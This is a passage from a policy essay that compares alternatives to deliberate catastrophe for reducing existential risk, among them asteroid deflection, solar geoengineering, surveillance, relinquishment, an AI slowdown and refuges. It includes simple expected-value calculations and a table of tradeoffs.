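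Governments also need to agree on the plan in advance. At a 2019 conference, experts worked through a fictional emergency in which spacecraft sent to ram an asteroid accidentally broke it apart, and a fragment hit New York. Barbee, Chodas and colleagues record in *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (2019) that nobody had sent the nuclear devices because governments had not settled the controversy over them in time.

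### Deterrence without nuclear winter

Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could rise above the rain clouds and block sunlight for years, an effect called *nuclear winter*. In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Baum (2015) cited studies finding that a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would cool the Earth by about 1.25°C within a year and put at least two billion people at risk of starvation. The world had about 16,000 nuclear weapons when he wrote. He proposed a limit of about 50 across all countries, and looked for other weapons that could deter an attack without endangering the whole world.

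This would make failures of deterrence less harmful but might make them more common. Suppose that today's arsenals carry a 0.5% yearly chance of a war that kills two billion people, which is 10 million expected deaths a year. If a war under the new arrangement would kill 50 million, it would have to be 40 times as likely to cause as many expected deaths. That margin would disappear if the smaller war grew, and Baum concedes that a war with 50 nuclear weapons could set off a new arms race and then a larger war.

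His tentative list of substitutes included non-contagious biological weapons, which an international treaty has banned since the 1970s. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist on these weapons, objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they make poor deterrents. Their effects are unpredictable, and a prepared country can limit the damage with masks, vaccines and early treatment. An attacker therefore relies on surprise, but a country can't deter anyone with a weapon it keeps secret. He also found the legal and moral implications of a biological arms race disturbing.

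On his *Debate Page*, Baum accepts that these weapons are "not so promising after all". He had published the idea openly, and the first critical essay appeared two days later. The better part of his proposal is the cut in nuclear arsenals, which does not depend on biological weapons. Its main weakness is that nuclear powers do not believe they would be safe with so few nuclear weapons.

### Dimming sunlight

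In *stratospheric aerosol injection*, aircraft would spray reflective particles, or gases that form them, high in the atmosphere to cool the Earth. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect for a year or two. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, cooling the world by about 1°C would take roughly as much sulfur dioxide every year as Mount Pinatubo released in 1991.

The particles last about a year, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the flights stopped, most of the hidden warming would return within one or two decades, which researchers call *termination shock*. Stopping safely would mean phasing the flights out slowly while greenhouse gas levels fell. Even a program meant only to hold warming to 1.5°C until emissions cuts took effect might have to run for more than a century.

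Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, worry most that a program that hid a lot of warming by spraying particles from aircraft would make other disasters worse. A nuclear war, for example, could destroy the aircraft while its smoke cooled the planet further, and rapid heating would follow as the smoke and particles cleared. They cite one model's estimate of a 0.9% chance per year of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which implies about a 60% chance over a century-long program.

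Others think the danger is manageable. SRM360's *What is termination shock?* points out that countries would have strong reasons to keep the program going and that only a long interruption would do major damage. *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk* also finds the danger overstated and considers conflict between states much harder to estimate. Tang and Kemp reply that governments often fail to act on strong incentives. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have been worth $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed too low.

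Both sides could be right about different programs. A short interruption would do little harm, and a long one would be dangerous mainly if the program had hidden a lot of warming. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, assumes that at low levels the damage from stopping grows faster than the hidden warming. If the damage grew with the square of the hidden warming, for instance, stopping a program that hid 0.3°C would do one-ninth as much damage as stopping one that hid 0.9°C. Tang and Kemp therefore see a small program as less dangerous, though they doubt that governments would keep it small.

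It is also unclear who would decide whether to use solar geoengineering, which could reduce rainfall in regions that never agreed to it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) describes research finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. Governments may be the greater concern. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage, while rules lag behind. Experts consulted for POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament, worried that no dedicated, binding international framework covers even the research.

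Turchin's point about opportunity cost applies here too, because a visible backup plan may weaken efforts to cut emissions. Even so, the Royal Society accepts that policymakers may one day judge the method "the less bad of two bad options". Unlike a deliberate disaster, the method could start small and would not need to hurt anyone to work.

### Surveillance and world government

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, such as a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. He hypothesizes that continued research will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless humanity changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every dangerous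 individual, and nobody can reliably stop a dangerous state. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

The two main remedies he considers are policing thorough enough to stop any individual and global governance strong enough to stop any state. To illustrate the first, he imagines everyone wearing a device that sends video and sound to monitoring stations. This might work against a black ball when nothing else would, but it could become a permanent tyranny, which many writers consider an existential catastrophe. Suppose it cut the risk from technology from 10% to 2% but had a 9% chance of ending in permanent tyranny. Humanity's chance of a good future would then be 0.98 × 0.91, or about 89%, slightly below the original 90%.

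Monitors would also make mistakes. Turchin asks how they could tell a scientist working on a safe virus from one working on a dangerous flu, and warns that large institutions that predict poorly tend to use too much force. If the system wrongly flagged one person in a million worldwide each year, it would flag about 8,000 innocent people. If there were ten real plots a year and it caught them all, more than 99% of its alarms would still be false.

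Governments could reduce both problems by monitoring a few dangerous materials and machines instead of everyone's daily life. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers ask for. Targeted monitoring would not stop a catastrophic weapon made from household materials, but nobody has discovered one, and the possibility is a weak reason to build a system for watching everyone that could be impossible to remove.

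### Giving up a technology

*Relinquishment* means deciding not to develop or use a technology. It avoids the dangerous technology, which is the main benefit of a setback, without causing a disaster. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in Wired magazine that people should give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

Japan is the usual precedent. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the country then went back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 until the 1860s, restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops and ordered fewer guns over time.

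Other historians dispute this. David Howell writes that the countryside was full of guns, which farmers used to protect crops from wild animals, and that regional lords kept guns in their armories. On his account, Japan controlled guns and had little military use for them during a long peace, but did not give them up. Even in Perrin's version, giving up guns depended on having a single dominant government on islands that few foreigners threatened. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan quickly rearmed.

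An advocate of deliberate catastrophe will say this proves that voluntary restraint fails when a rival does not hold back too. Biological weapons are stronger evidence for that claim. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its program, and the West learned the program's size only after insiders such as the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

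But the American decision still made sense. Officials saw little military value in these weapons, so Soviet cheating did not force them to restart their own program. Restraint is much harder when the technology brings wealth and power, as AI does. Giving up a technology also means giving up its benefits, including any protection it could provide. For example, Turchin says relinquishment would prevent people from settling space.

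### Protective technology first

Bostrom's *differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Before the tools for engineering pathogens become cheap, governments could pay for faster vaccine production, cleaner indoor air and better detection of new diseases.

The protective half of this idea best answers the advocate's objection because it does not require rivals to cooperate. A country with clean indoor air is safer from an epidemic even if no other country does the same. The plan does not require anyone to die, and investors can move their money if a project fails.

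Its main weakness is that people can't always tell in advance which technologies will protect them. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a method for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one toward it. Research on defenses against disease can give more people access to dangerous germs, as it did after the anthrax letters. The defense may also arrive too late.

### A negotiated slowdown of AI

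The leading countries could agree to limit AI training and monitor chips, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, without first deciding whether to enforce the limit by attack.

The advocate's objection is strongest here, and a simple calculation shows when it succeeds. Suppose a government values an outcome at 10 if it and its rival both hold back, 4 if both race, 8 if only it races, and 0 if only the rival does. Let x be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10x on average, and racing is worth 8x + 4(1 − x). Holding back is therefore better if

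x > 2/3

A government that is only 50% confident its rival will hold back will race, even though it would prefer that neither did. Inspections that raised its confidence to 80% would change its decision. But if racing alone were worth 12, the government would race however much it trusted its rival, and the agreement would need penalties that made cheating less attractive.

By late 2026 governments had not negotiated a slowdown, and the White House accord does not limit the pace of development. The companies that paused training or testing after the summer's incidents could resume whenever they chose. Their pauses are weak evidence of whether companies or countries would hold to a pause while a competitor caught up.

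Delaying advanced AI also means losing any lives it would have saved in the meantime. But governments can shorten or end a slowdown when they learn more, which nobody could do with a collapse.

A deliberate setback would not solve the problem of rivals either, because it would damage some countries more than others, and the least damaged could take the lead in building the same technology. The survivors would still need an agreement, but would have less trust and fewer inspectors.

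### Refuges and food reserves

Refuges and food reserves would help people survive a catastrophe that no one had prevented. Wells recommended survival colonies for this reason. Turchin prefers converted nuclear submarines, remote islands and bunkers. His study of submarine refuges with Brian Green describes eight stages, from a million-dollar start to a hundred-billion-dollar project, with preparation times of 5 to 30 years.

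Measures such as refuges improve the chance of recovery, which the setback argument depends on, without anyone causing a disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance of collapse this century and a 90% chance of recovery afterward, which makes the chance of permanent ruin 1%. Refuges that raised the chance of recovery to 95% would halve the chance of ruin to 0.5%.

Food is a harder problem than shelter. Smoke from a nuclear war could stay in the stratosphere for a decade or more, but the world's grain stocks would last only a few months. Storing several years of food for everyone would be very expensive, and buying it could raise prices for people who are already hungry. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce propose preparing to produce food that needs little sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood.

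The main weakness of refuges is that they protect against only some disasters. A bunker might save people from an epidemic or a moderate asteroid impact, but probably not from a hostile AI that could look for them. Turchin guesses that, if the catastrophe is otherwise certain, survival plans have a 1% chance of success, compared with 10% for some version of prevention. Refuges could also make leaders who expect places in them more reckless.

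### How the proposals compare

The fourth premise requires more than the fact that each of these measures might fail. Suppose that four of them each have an independent 10% chance of preventing the larger catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 34%. A general collapse would probably end all four, so its own chance of preventing the larger catastrophe would have to exceed 34%, not just 10%. The real combined chance could be lower, because several of the measures depend on the same governments cooperating, but protective technologies and refuges can make progress even when diplomacy fails.

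The measures also differ from a deliberate catastrophe in ways that a probability of success leaves out:

| Proposal | Is harm intended or only risked? | Is it reversible? | Who consents? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate catastrophe | Intended, or accepted as a certain side effect | No | Not the victims | A person or small group, probably in secret |
| Nuclear explosives for asteroids | Risked | Yes, until someone uses them | At most, countries that agree to the plan | Nuclear-armed governments |
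| Deterrence without nuclear winter | Threatened, and intended if deterrence fails | Mostly, because countries could rebuild their arsenals | Not the people under threat | Nuclear-armed governments |
| Aerosol injection | Risked, with some regional harm possible | Only slowly, once it hides much warming | Participating countries, but perhaps not every affected region | Governments able to carry it out |
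| Worldwide surveillance and government | Risked, with a certain loss of privacy | Perhaps not, if rulers entrench themselves | Everyone only if all can vote on it and later repeal it | A global authority |
| Relinquishment | Risked, through lost benefits | Usually | Those who agree to stop, but not everyone who loses the benefits | Governments and researchers |
| Protective technology first | Risked, through misuse | Spending is, but knowledge is hard to take back | Voters and funders, in part | Governments, funders and researchers |
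| Negotiated slowdown of AI | Risked, through delayed benefits | Yes | Participating countries | Governments, by treaty |
| Refuges and food reserves | Risked, through higher food prices or recklessness | Yes | The people who use them and, in part, those who pay | Governments or private groups |
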